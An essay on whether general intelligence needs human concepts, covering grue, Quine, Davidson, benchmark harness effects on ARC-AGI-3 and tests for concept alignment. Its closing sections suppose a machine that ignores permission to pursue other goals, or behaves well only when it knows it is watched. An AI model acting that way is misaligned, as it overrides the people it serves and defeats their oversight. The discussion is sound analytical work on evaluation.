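Vision and language networks seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. The shared categories are some evidence for convergence, since networks trained on text and on pictures could have had nothing in common. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the networks may agree partly because both learned from what people notice. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

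"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that colours have roughly the same arrangement in human perception, in the statistics of images and in the statistics of text. But the text came from people with human eyes, and most cameras record the three bands of light that suit human vision. A machine that sensed thirty bands might arrange colours quite differently.

Similar architecture may also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, and concludes that the similarity that remains after training reflects shared design and data and is not evidence of a common model of reality. Both figures are CKA scores, which Gröger and colleagues found can be inflated, so the exact values deserve some caution.

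Other critics object to the description of what the networks converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but denies that a "statistical model of reality" is something a representation could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, because a correlation could be spurious. Both objections matter here because two networks can arrange items similarly but use the arrangement for different inferences.

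### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show that observations alone don't determine which concepts to use. Something is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, someone who generalises with "green" expects an emerald first dug up in 2031 to be green, while someone who generalises with "grue" expects it to be blue.

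Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

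According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman's paradox shows that learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates that support generalisation and those that don't. Goodman based this distinction on past use, arguing that we should prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many predictions. That may be good advice for people, but it gives a machine with a different record of successful predictions a reason to keep its own vocabulary.

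*The New Riddle of Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that there is a neutral perspective on colour, and that a reasoner can be fairly confident, but not certain, of having it. This view gets some support from the fact that a device can detect green from light alone but also needs a clock to detect grue. That is a reason to expect systems to converge on concepts of simple physical properties, at least if they can build similar instruments.

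A machine that used "grue" to predict the colour of emeralds would be wrong from 2030 onwards and would have to change its concepts or keep failing. The example is therefore a poor model of a successful alien mind, but it does show that something besides the data has to favour some groupings over others. The theorem about natural latents applies only to systems that already make the same predictions about the observables, so it doesn't cover a green-user and a grue-user, who disagree about future emeralds. Goodman's puzzle is about how systems could come to make the same predictions.

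### Senses, goals and resources

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Koepke and colleagues cite his examples of a tick's world of temperature differences and a bat's world of echoes. A system can't use a distinction if neither its senses nor its instruments respond to it. Better instruments can reduce the differences between these perceptual worlds, as they have for people, who can now detect radio waves and magnetic fields.

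Machines with the same senses can form different concepts if their goals differ. Suppose several machines agree on every chemical fact about tap water, seawater, milk and bleach, but each can use only two groups to sort things. A machine that looks after guests should put tap water with milk, because people can drink both. A machine that waters lettuces should put tap water on its own. A machine that keeps moisture out of a grain store may put all four liquids in one group and use the other for dry things.

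Minsky expected shared limits on resources to push minds towards shared ideas, but those limits can differ greatly in size. People can keep track of only a few things at once, so a broad concept such as "dirt" is useful to them. A cleaning robot that could track every particle in a room might have little use for it. Any finite system will face pressure to summarise, but one with a thousand times our memory may not need the same summaries.

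### From temperature to consent

Some concepts follow regularities that would exist without people, while others depend on human bodies or on what people do together. Most everyday words fall between these extremes, so the table gives only a rough ordering.

| Concept | Why the grouping is useful | Systems likely to arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | It keeps track of separate things | Almost any system that plans |
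| Temperature | Many separate measurements agree on it | Systems that sense or predict heat |
| Chair | People have knees and hips and get tired | Systems with bodies like ours, or that work with people |
| Rude | A community has expectations about behaviour | Systems that deal with that community |
| Consent | People can refuse, and others have to respect a refusal | Systems that live under such rules or study them |

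Chairs have little in common physically. A beanbag, a throne and a barber's chair differ in shape, weight and material, and people don't usually call a tree stump of the right height a chair, even though they sit on it. An intelligent machine that moved on wheels and never rested would have no reason of its own to group chairs together.

To tell whether a patient has consented to an operation, a system has to consider what the patient knew, whether anyone applied pressure, and whether a refusal would have stopped the surgeon. Two patients may sign the same form when only one of them has consented. A species whose members could not keep secrets from one another, or could not refuse a request, might never develop the concept of consent, however intelligent it was.

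A system that lives among people has good reason to learn these concepts, because they help predict what people will do. Consent affects contracts, medical records, court judgments and private quarrels, so a system that observed all of these might find consent a useful summary of their common pattern. In that setting, consent could even come close to being a natural latent. "Rude" is less likely to qualify across the whole world, since one community's behaviour may be a poor guide to another's expectations. But learning a concept from people is different from arriving at it independently, and a machine could achieve many goals before it had any contact with people.

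Physical regularities don't always favour human concepts. Chemists can identify H2O by its boiling point, its density or the light it absorbs, and these methods agree. If minds converge on what independent measurements agree about, they should converge on H2O. But Malt's experiments suggested that the everyday concept of water also depends on use and source. An alien chemist might therefore have the concept of H2O but find the everyday human concept of water peculiar.

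### Gavagai

All these comparisons assume there is a fact about which concepts a system has. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine questioned this in 1960 with a story about a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker might mean "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage.

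The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the question uses the speaker's word for "same", which the linguist might also have mistranslated. If the word really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes even if the two gavagais are an ear and a foot. Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speaker would ever say, as long as differences in how they translate some words were offset by differences in how they translate others. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

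Wentworth and Lorell begin with a related problem that Quine popularised, which is that different models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They reply that language works in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that human babies share strong expectations about what words refer to, but it doesn't show that a machine would share them.

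Natural latents also do not resolve Quine's puzzle. Whenever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, so information about one is also information about the other. The theorem guarantees that one system's information can be recovered from the other's, but not that both systems are thinking about whole animals.

Quine's puzzle about translation barely weakens the distinction between human concepts and general intelligence. If two translations fit everything a machine could ever say or do, choosing the wrong one will never lead to a false prediction. But the household machine's concept of water differs detectably from a person's, because the machine answers ninety litres where a person answers three. Quine's argument may leave several acceptable translations of the machine's word, but they don't include "water" in the visitor's everyday sense.

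### Davidson and the wholly foreign mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a wholly different way of conceiving the world made no sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) describes a conceptual scheme as something supposed to organise experience and make it intelligible. Davidson associates each scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another (*Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Minds with a different scheme would have a language that nobody could translate into ours.

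Davidson considered ruling out a wholly foreign conceptual scheme on the grounds that whatever we can't translate is not a language. He rejected this argument because it makes the conclusion true by definition. He asked instead what a scheme is supposed to do. If it organises the world, there must be several things for it to organise, just as there must be clothes in a wardrobe before anyone can tidy it. If a language picks out several things that we can also pick out, a translator can start with those. If a scheme instead fits the evidence, and fits all of it, then it is true. A wholly foreign scheme would therefore be a language that was true but impossible for us to translate.

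The argument depends on the claim that this combination is unintelligible. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) lists this claim among the argument's numbered premises. Davidson supported it with Tarski's work on truth. We explain what it is for a French sentence to be true by saying, for instance, that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the French sentence, so he held that we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translating it.

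Davidson treated partial failures of translation differently from complete ones. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a boat you would call a ketch and admires the "yawl". The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. You have to choose the explanation that makes better sense of everything else the friend says and does, which requires assuming that you agree about most things. Davidson concluded that no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, so even a partial difference never gives us definite grounds for saying there are two conceptual schemes.

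*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* objects that Davidson confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with its actually speaking one. This is a strong objection to the claim that no wholly foreign mind could exist. There may be thinkers we could never recognise as thinkers. But nobody could offer such a thinker as an example of general intelligence without concepts like ours, because nobody could show that it was intelligent.

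Even if we tried to recognise a machine's intelligence from its behaviour alone, without translating anything, we would still rely on our own concepts. Suppose we watched a deep-sea machine find its way through caves and repair its own limbs. To describe its behaviour as navigation or repair, we have to attribute goals to it and pick out the objects it is dealing with, and we use our own concepts to do both. Minsky gave a similar answer to a critic who asked whether storms and stones might be intelligent in some other way. He replied that it makes no sense to use the same word if we can't say how their intelligence resembles ours.

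Another objection concerns partial differences. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that there can be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language is translatable, and that Davidson reaches the opposite conclusion through an equivocation. The household machine shows why someone might think so. We can express its concept in English as "H2O, wherever it is found", so its language is translatable. But describing a concept is different from relying on it, and the visitor doesn't use that grouping to decide what to count, drink or save in a drought.

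Davidson could answer that this is only a difference in interests and beliefs, and that calling it a different scheme adds nothing. Whether he is right matters little to the question of whether intelligence requires human concepts. Having different concepts here means only grouping things differently and drawing different inferences from those groupings, and the visitor and the machine do both.

His account of interpretation still limits how much such a machine could differ from us in ways we could recognise. The visitor can tell that the machine means something unusual by "water" only because they agree about what a litre is, which objects in the kitchen are people, how much H2O a body contains and how to add. If they had disagreed about all of that, the answer "ninety litres" would have meant nothing to the visitor. A general intelligence that we could identify would therefore share a good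 deal with us, most likely including Minsky's objects, causes and quantities. It could still lack concepts that are common in ordinary conversation, such as "chair", "rude" and "consent".

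## How to evaluate a system that uses words differently

During a drought, a farmer asks the household machine whether there is any water left in the barn. It answers that there are about forty litres. The farmer finds only an empty trough and a thirsty goat, because the machine counted the water in the goat's body.

The answer was useless to the farmer, but an examiner can't tell from it what went wrong. To judge how intelligent the machine is, or whether to leave it in charge of the goat, the examiner has to find out what produced the answer.

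### Four explanations for forty litres

As with the ninety litres in the kitchen, the cause could be a different concept, a false belief or poor reasoning. The machine may be counting the water in the goat's body, which is roughly forty litres for a goat of about 65 kilograms. It may not know that the trough, which held forty litres at breakfast, has a leak. Or it may know how much water has drained away but fail to subtract that amount.

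The remaining possibility is that an auxiliary factor, something other than the tested ability, affected the result. For example, the time limit might be so short that the machine repeats the breakfast figure without checking later readings it already has.

| Explanation | What the farmer could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different concept | Lead the goat outside and ask again | The answer falls to about zero |
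| False belief | Show the machine the empty trough | It corrects itself and answers similar questions well |
| Poor reasoning | State both readings in the question and allow plenty of time | It still says forty litres, or its answers vary |
| Auxiliary factor | Allow more time without giving any new information | The error disappears |

Auxiliary factors are worth checking first, because a time limit that spoils one answer could spoil the answers to every other test. More than one explanation can also apply at once. For example, a machine with an unusual concept of water may also be wrong about the trough.

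The first explanation needs the most care, since an examiner could excuse almost any mistake by saying that the machine meant something else. But it can be tested. If "water" includes the water in animals, a second goat of the same size should raise the answer to about eighty litres, which none of the other explanations predicts. A claim about a machine's concepts is credible when it correctly predicts answers the examiner hasn't yet heard. A single odd answer is weak evidence, which is also why Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't treat isolated errors as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

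### Failures caused by the test

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can perform badly.

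Psychologists use this distinction to question both people's successes and their failures, but researchers studying language models use it almost entirely to question successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphic bias, which is attributing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. They argue that it leads to the opposite bias. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability being tested.

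Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". One was to ask the model to choose sentence 1 or 2, and the other was to compare the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can follow grammar without being able to make the explicit judgment that the question requires. Young children who speak correctly may also be unable to say which of two sentences is wrong.

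Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human experiment.

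A dispute about analogies is harder to resolve. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or exceed the average person on puzzles such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. This reply can be tested by having a program do the counting. If a model still failed, difficulty with counting would not explain the failure.

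Some failures depend on how much computation a model uses. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a network that refines its internal state several times before it answers. They had it fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who was making lamps out of glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few rounds of refinement the network favoured "jars", but after more rounds on the same question the same network favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

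A network can also have a general method for solving a type of problem and still do badly on new examples, because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this in small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The networks did better on new problems once further training removed the memorised answers.

Auxiliary factors could be used to excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary factor only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They think the most direct way to find out whether such a factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. They also warn that researchers can find features that contribute little to what the network does, and may be too quick to describe what they find in human terms. The farmer can often learn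 enough by changing one condition at a time, which is easier.

### Successes by unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf describe another error, mechanistic chauvinism, which affects how we evaluate systems that do well. It is the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's method and the human one as evidence that the model's solution isn't general. They sum up the attitude as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

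A model that has learned a general procedure for addition, for example, is competent at it even if no person adds that way, but a model that has only memorised a large table of sums is not, because it can't deal with a sum outside the table. To tell the two apart, an examiner should use numbers the model is unlikely to have seen. A model whose table contains only the sums of numbers below 1,000 will fail at 1,204 + 3,377, while a model using any general procedure will give 4,581.

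Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start by looking for abilities like ours. As researchers learn how models work, they may revise their list of abilities until it suits machines better than people. This approach borrows the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of "investigative kinds", which guide the search without setting conditions that every thinker must meet. An objector might still call the human way of thinking the only suitable yardstick, on the grounds that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and that language models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that if the definition of an ability includes its physical basis, a silicon computer can't have that ability, whatever experiments show.

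This reply works best for tasks like addition, where answers can be judged without comparing them to human ones. On subjective questions, the model's answers still have to resemble human answers, although its method doesn't have to resemble the human one.

The chauvinist is also partly right that unfamiliar methods carry risk. We know from long experience where people tend to go wrong in arithmetic, but we can't use that experience to predict where an unfamiliar procedure will fail. An unfamiliar method is therefore a good reason to test a system on a wider range of cases, but not to dismiss its successes.

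### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A recent dispute over scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an auxiliary factor. The test, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, and about 500 members of the public provided the human results.

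In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between requests. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations.

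| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did 34 points better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reusing its earlier work evidently helped Astra more than thinking harder about each move.

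OpenAI had investigated the same issue in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes. But the experiment was a sensible test for an auxiliary factor, because it changed what the model could remember without changing the model itself or the games.

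ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Whether the lost reasoning is an auxiliary factor depends on the ability being measured. If it is the ability to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, then discarding what the model has worked out can make the score understate that ability. If it includes deciding what to write down for later, then bad notes are part of the failure. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

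The harness also determines which system a score describes. A company that plans to use Astra with its memory features should look at results that include those features. Someone comparing models from different companies needs to use the same harness for each. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

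Neither of Astra's scores shows whether it is generally intelligent. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the real world's complexity. The scores are also weak evidence of whether Astra shares human concepts, because the games, like Chollet's earlier puzzles, rely on only a few basic ones.

The test may not separate the best models for much longer. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Records of how models play can be informative even when their scores are close. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier models. Both scored below 0.5%, so their scores alone showed almost nothing about what they were doing wrong.

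### A translation check

A system with plenty of time and memory may still give odd answers because it uses words differently from people. To test for this, an examiner can run a translation check, fitting a mapping from the system's words to ours on some items and testing it on others.

Suppose a machine sorts 200 kitchen objects under ten labels, such as "cup", "bowl" and "pan". People sort the same objects, and the machine's labels match theirs for 62% of them. The machine may be bad at sorting, or it may sort well but swap some of the labels.

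The examiner divides the objects at random into two groups of 100. In the first group, most things the machine calls "cup" are things people call "bowl", so the examiner translates the machine's "cup" as "bowl", and does the same for its other labels. The mapping is one-to-one, so each of the machine's labels gets a different human label. The examiner then fixes the mapping and applies it to the other 100 objects:

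agreement = (new objects for which m(s(x)) = h(x)) / (all new objects)

Here s(x) is the machine's label for object x, m is the mapping, and h(x) is the label people most often give the object. If agreement on the new objects rises to 94%, the machine was probably using different labels for much the same groups. A rise to only 64% doesn't support that conclusion, because two more matches out of 100 could easily be chance.

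The higher figure could have a simple explanation. Suppose the machine uses six labels as people do, but calls bowls "cups", cups "jugs", jugs "pans" and pans "bowls". These four groups contain 34 of every 100 objects. Suppose it also makes a genuine mistake about 6% of the time. It would then agree with people on 94% of the other 66 objects, or about 62 out of 100, and correcting the four labels would raise its agreement to 94.

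The examiner needs new objects because a mapping can fit the first group by luck. Even a machine that picked its labels at random would typically seem to agree with people on more than a quarter of the objects used for fitting, if the examiner could choose the best human label for each machine label and use the same human label twice. Its agreement would fall to about 10% on new objects.

An unrestricted mapping is much worse. The examiner could decide that "cup" means a bowl when the machine applies it to the blue dish, a pan when it applies it to the dented one, and so on for all 200 objects. Any machine would then be right every time, even one that chose its labels at random. The examiner also couldn't use such a mapping to predict how the machine would label the next object.

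If a short mapping from the machine's labels to human ones corrects a large share of its answers, the machine's use of words follows a pattern. Matching ten labels one-to-one with ten others takes about 22 bits to specify, because there are about 3.6 million ways to do it. A separate correction for each of 200 objects takes about 664 bits, which is as much as listing the human labels themselves, so a mapping that long only reproduces the answers people gave.

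The labels in this check should come from people, not from a dictionary or the examiner. Ying and colleagues recommend this for any test of human-likeness, along with recording how much people disagree. If a typical person matches the most common human label on 95% of the objects, a machine that matches it on 94% is about as close to the group as that person is.

Passing the check shows only that the machine and people group these objects similarly. Quine's rival translations would also pass, and so would a machine that grouped birds as we do but rated the penguin as more typical than the robin.

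### When categories overlap

A failed check is also ambiguous, because relabelling works only if each of the machine's groups roughly matches one of ours. A group may instead overlap with several of ours.

Suppose people sort bottles into drinks and cleaning products, while the machine sorts them by whether their contents are mostly water. Its watery group contains 20 bottles, of which people call 11 drinks and 9 cleaning products. The machine gets 11 right if the examiner translates the group's label as "drink" and 9 if the translation is "cleaning product". No other translation would raise the score above 11, even though the machine has made no mistakes by its own standard.

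One sign that the machine follows a consistent rule is that it sorts the same bottles the same way a week later, since careless sorting would probably change. A better sign is that somebody can state the rule in other terms. If "more than half H2O" predicts the machine's labels for 95 of 100 new bottles, the machine has a stable concept that people can describe. The examiner can then predict a bottle's label from its chemistry, but still can't tell from the label whether the bottle holds a drink or a cleaning product.

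More elaborate rules could combine many properties, but they again risk excusing every mistake. A rule about H2O with one exception is plausible, but one with 40 exceptions was probably fitted to the machine's mistakes and should fail on new bottles. If no reasonably short rule predicts what the machine does, the examiner has no evidence that it has a concept, but still can't be certain that it lacks one.

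### Tests in the system's own terms

Once the examiner knows roughly what a machine's words mean, the machine can answer questions in its own vocabulary. The household machine counts the water in the goat's body, so the examiner might ask how much water will be in the barn tomorrow if the goat spends a hot day without drinking. Suppose the machine predicts a fall from 40 litres to 37. The examiner can weigh the goat before and after a short part of the day, compare the loss with the machine's prediction for that period, and then give the goat a drink. This tests the machine's knowledge of goats and heat without requiring it to use "water" as the farmer does.

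A test of learning has to change the correct answer. The examiner could move the machine to a barn where the goat's water comes through a pipe, and record how many mistakes it makes before its predictions improve. Another test is to teach the machine the farmer's meaning of "water". If it needs ten examples and then applies the new meaning correctly to ponds, melons and wet hay, it has learned a foreign concept quickly. If it still gets the hay wrong after a thousand examples, that counts against its ability to learn, even though its own concept was consistent.

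Tests of whether a system reaches its goals depend least on words, as Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand that it made up as it played. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the order of its next moves. In one game it planned changes to two coloured mechanisms by writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, though an examiner who compared its notes with a person's might give them low marks.

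The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so people who gave up don't make the baseline easier to beat. This result is good evidence that Astra's notes, or the hidden reasoning it kept alongside them, described the games accurately. It is weaker evidence that Astra used unfamiliar concepts, because words such as "extend" and "shorten" seem to mean what people would expect.

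In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to model combat and the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the people in its tests had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The test therefore can't be used to compare Astra with people, but it shows a system building a model of an unfamiliar situation and checking it.

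### Two verdicts

These tests can show that a machine learns and reasons well, but an employer also needs to know whether it shares the concepts its job requires. The examiner should therefore judge the two separately. The household machine might learn and reason well but lack the concepts for some jobs. It needs hardly any concepts that depend on people's customs to mend a pump, but it needs concepts such as harm and permission to look after guests.

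Suppose the owner tells a machine never to enter a guest's room without permission, and the machine takes "permission" to mean that nobody has refused. If it knocks and an awake guest says "come in" or "not now", it does the right thing. If the guest is asleep, it goes in because nobody refuses.

An examiner who relies on an average might miss this problem. Out of 100 situations in a test, perhaps six involve somebody who is asleep, unconscious or too young to decide. A machine that judged all six wrongly and the rest correctly would score 94%, the same score that was reassuring for cups and bowls. But its errors are systematic, and they occur in the situations where people depend most on the rule. A test for this job should include many such situations and report the results on them separately.

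The instruction "do no harm" could fail in the same way. If the machine takes "harm" to mean only bodily injury, it will move a hot pan away from a child but may also read a guest's diary aloud at dinner. Its reasoning could be faultless in both cases. An owner who assumes the machine knows what people mean by "harm" because it is intelligent is confusing general intelligence with having human concepts.

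For the second verdict, sharing a concept means applying it reliably when the task requires it, even if the machine also has a different concept of its own.

### Concepts before values

Researchers who want AI systems to act as people want often focus on values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to align the concepts they use to understand the world before aligning their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do. It shows that ignoring differences in concepts can lead to systematic mistakes about values.

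A made-up example shows how this can happen. The machine sees the farmer walk past a full rain barrel and fetch drinking water from a distant well. It starts with a 90% probability that the farmer wants to save effort and 10% that the farmer enjoys the walk. It counts rainwater as drinking water and assumes the farmer does too. Someone who shared that concept and wanted to save effort would pass the barrel only 5% of the time, while someone who enjoyed the walk would pass it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, the machine concludes:

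P(enjoys the walk) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

But the farmer may not consider rainwater fit to drink. Suppose the machine gives this a probability of one half, and expects a farmer with that concept to pass the barrel 90% of the time, whether or not the farmer enjoys walking. The average chance that an effort-saving farmer passes the barrel is now 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.475, so

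P(enjoys the walk) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.475) ≈ 0.17

More observations make the first machine worse. If the farmer walks past the barrel again the next day, the machine that assumes a shared concept assigns a 97% probability to the farmer enjoying the walk, while the machine that considers both concepts stays at about 18%. The first machine might then leave the water for the farmer to carry so that the farmer can enjoy the walk.

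Rane and colleagues propose the second machine's approach, which is to infer a person's concepts and values together. This requires more evidence, because the machine has more explanations to choose between. It can't tell from the farmer's route alone whether the farmer avoids rainwater or enjoys walking. It could ask, or it could put a jug of well water by the door and see whether the farmer still goes out.

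### Loosemore and the hidden exception

The machine that entered the sleeping guest's room had a concept that matched ours in ordinary cases but differed sharply in a few others. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore debated this danger online with a critic who worried about how an AGI would distinguish giving people choices from forcing them. The AGI might agree with us nearly all the time but fail to count psychological manipulation as force.

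Loosemore illustrated the worry with a traveller who learns a foreign verb that seems to mean "cook". People use it for rice, bread and tea. Then they use it for carving initials into a tree and hitting someone on the head with a rock, and insist that all these uses express one concept. Loosemore thought a certain kind of AI would never produce surprises like this.

In the systems he favoured, a concept consists of a very large number of weak connections to other concepts, and no single connection is decisive. Manipulation would count as force without being listed as a special case, because it involves deliberate deception, deception is connected with harm, and harm with unfriendliness. He expected different systems built this way to arrive at similar concepts. Where two concepts overlapped imperfectly, he thought a system could form a more complicated "translator" concept to bridge them.

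The critic replied that such a concept goes wrong only if many connections go wrong together, which is unlikely only if their errors are largely independent. Suppose a concept relies on a majority vote among eleven clues, and each clue is misleading in one in five unfamiliar situations. If the clues mislead independently, the majority will be wrong in about 1.2% of those situations, and adding more clues lowers that figure further. If the clues all mislead in the same situations, the majority will be wrong in 20% of unfamiliar situations, however many clues there are.

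Loosemore agreed that they had found the source of their disagreement, but maintained that the connections would be extremely independent. He also accepted that nobody could guarantee mathematically that such a system would behave correctly. The critic has the stronger case on correlation, because clues learned from the same experience can easily share a blind spot. If the household machine has only dealt with guests who were awake, every clue it has about permission comes from people who could say no. Language models can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it, which is another reason not to assume that a dense network of associations prevents surprises.

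As another safeguard, Loosemore expected developers to raise an AGI from an infant state, compare its concepts and motives with ours as it grew, and correct any deviations. Nobody would then have to translate an adult mind's concepts from scratch. These comparisons could catch many problems early, but only in situations the developers thought to check.

The critic suggested moving a system through a series of unfamiliar contexts to see whether its concepts still work, which could help settle the matter. The translation check can include this test if the examiner fits the mapping on one kind of situation and tests it on another, instead of dividing situations at random. For example, the examiner might fit a mapping for "permission" on conversations with awake adults, then test it on cases involving sleeping guests, small children and people who have been threatened. If agreement stays high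 across several such changes, that supports Loosemore's optimism about the system, but if it collapses, the high score on familiar cases was misleading.

### Understanding a concept without acting on it

A machine may share people's concepts exactly and still not do what they want. A burglar knows what permission is, and uses that knowledge to decide when to hide. A machine could understand what guests mean by permission and enter their rooms anyway, because it has some other goal.

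This reply doesn't refute Rane and colleagues, who call concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, not a substitute for it. Loosemore would probably answer that in his design, the many weak connections that define manipulation also govern the system's motives, so a system that recognised manipulation would be inclined to avoid it. But that inclination would come from his design. The burglar example shows that general intelligence alone doesn't provide it.

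The examiner therefore needs to test what the machine understands separately from what it does. To test understanding, the examiner can describe a hundred visits to guests' rooms and ask which ones the guests would object to. To test action, the examiner can give the machine a reason to enter a room at once, such as a tap left running in an empty bath, and see whether it still waits for permission.

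If a machine can't predict when people will object to its entering, it needs to learn the concept of permission. If it predicts the objections well and goes in anyway, more teaching won't help, and the owner has to change its goals or lock the doors. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a machine that understands what people object to may also understand that it is being watched, and may behave well only for that reason.
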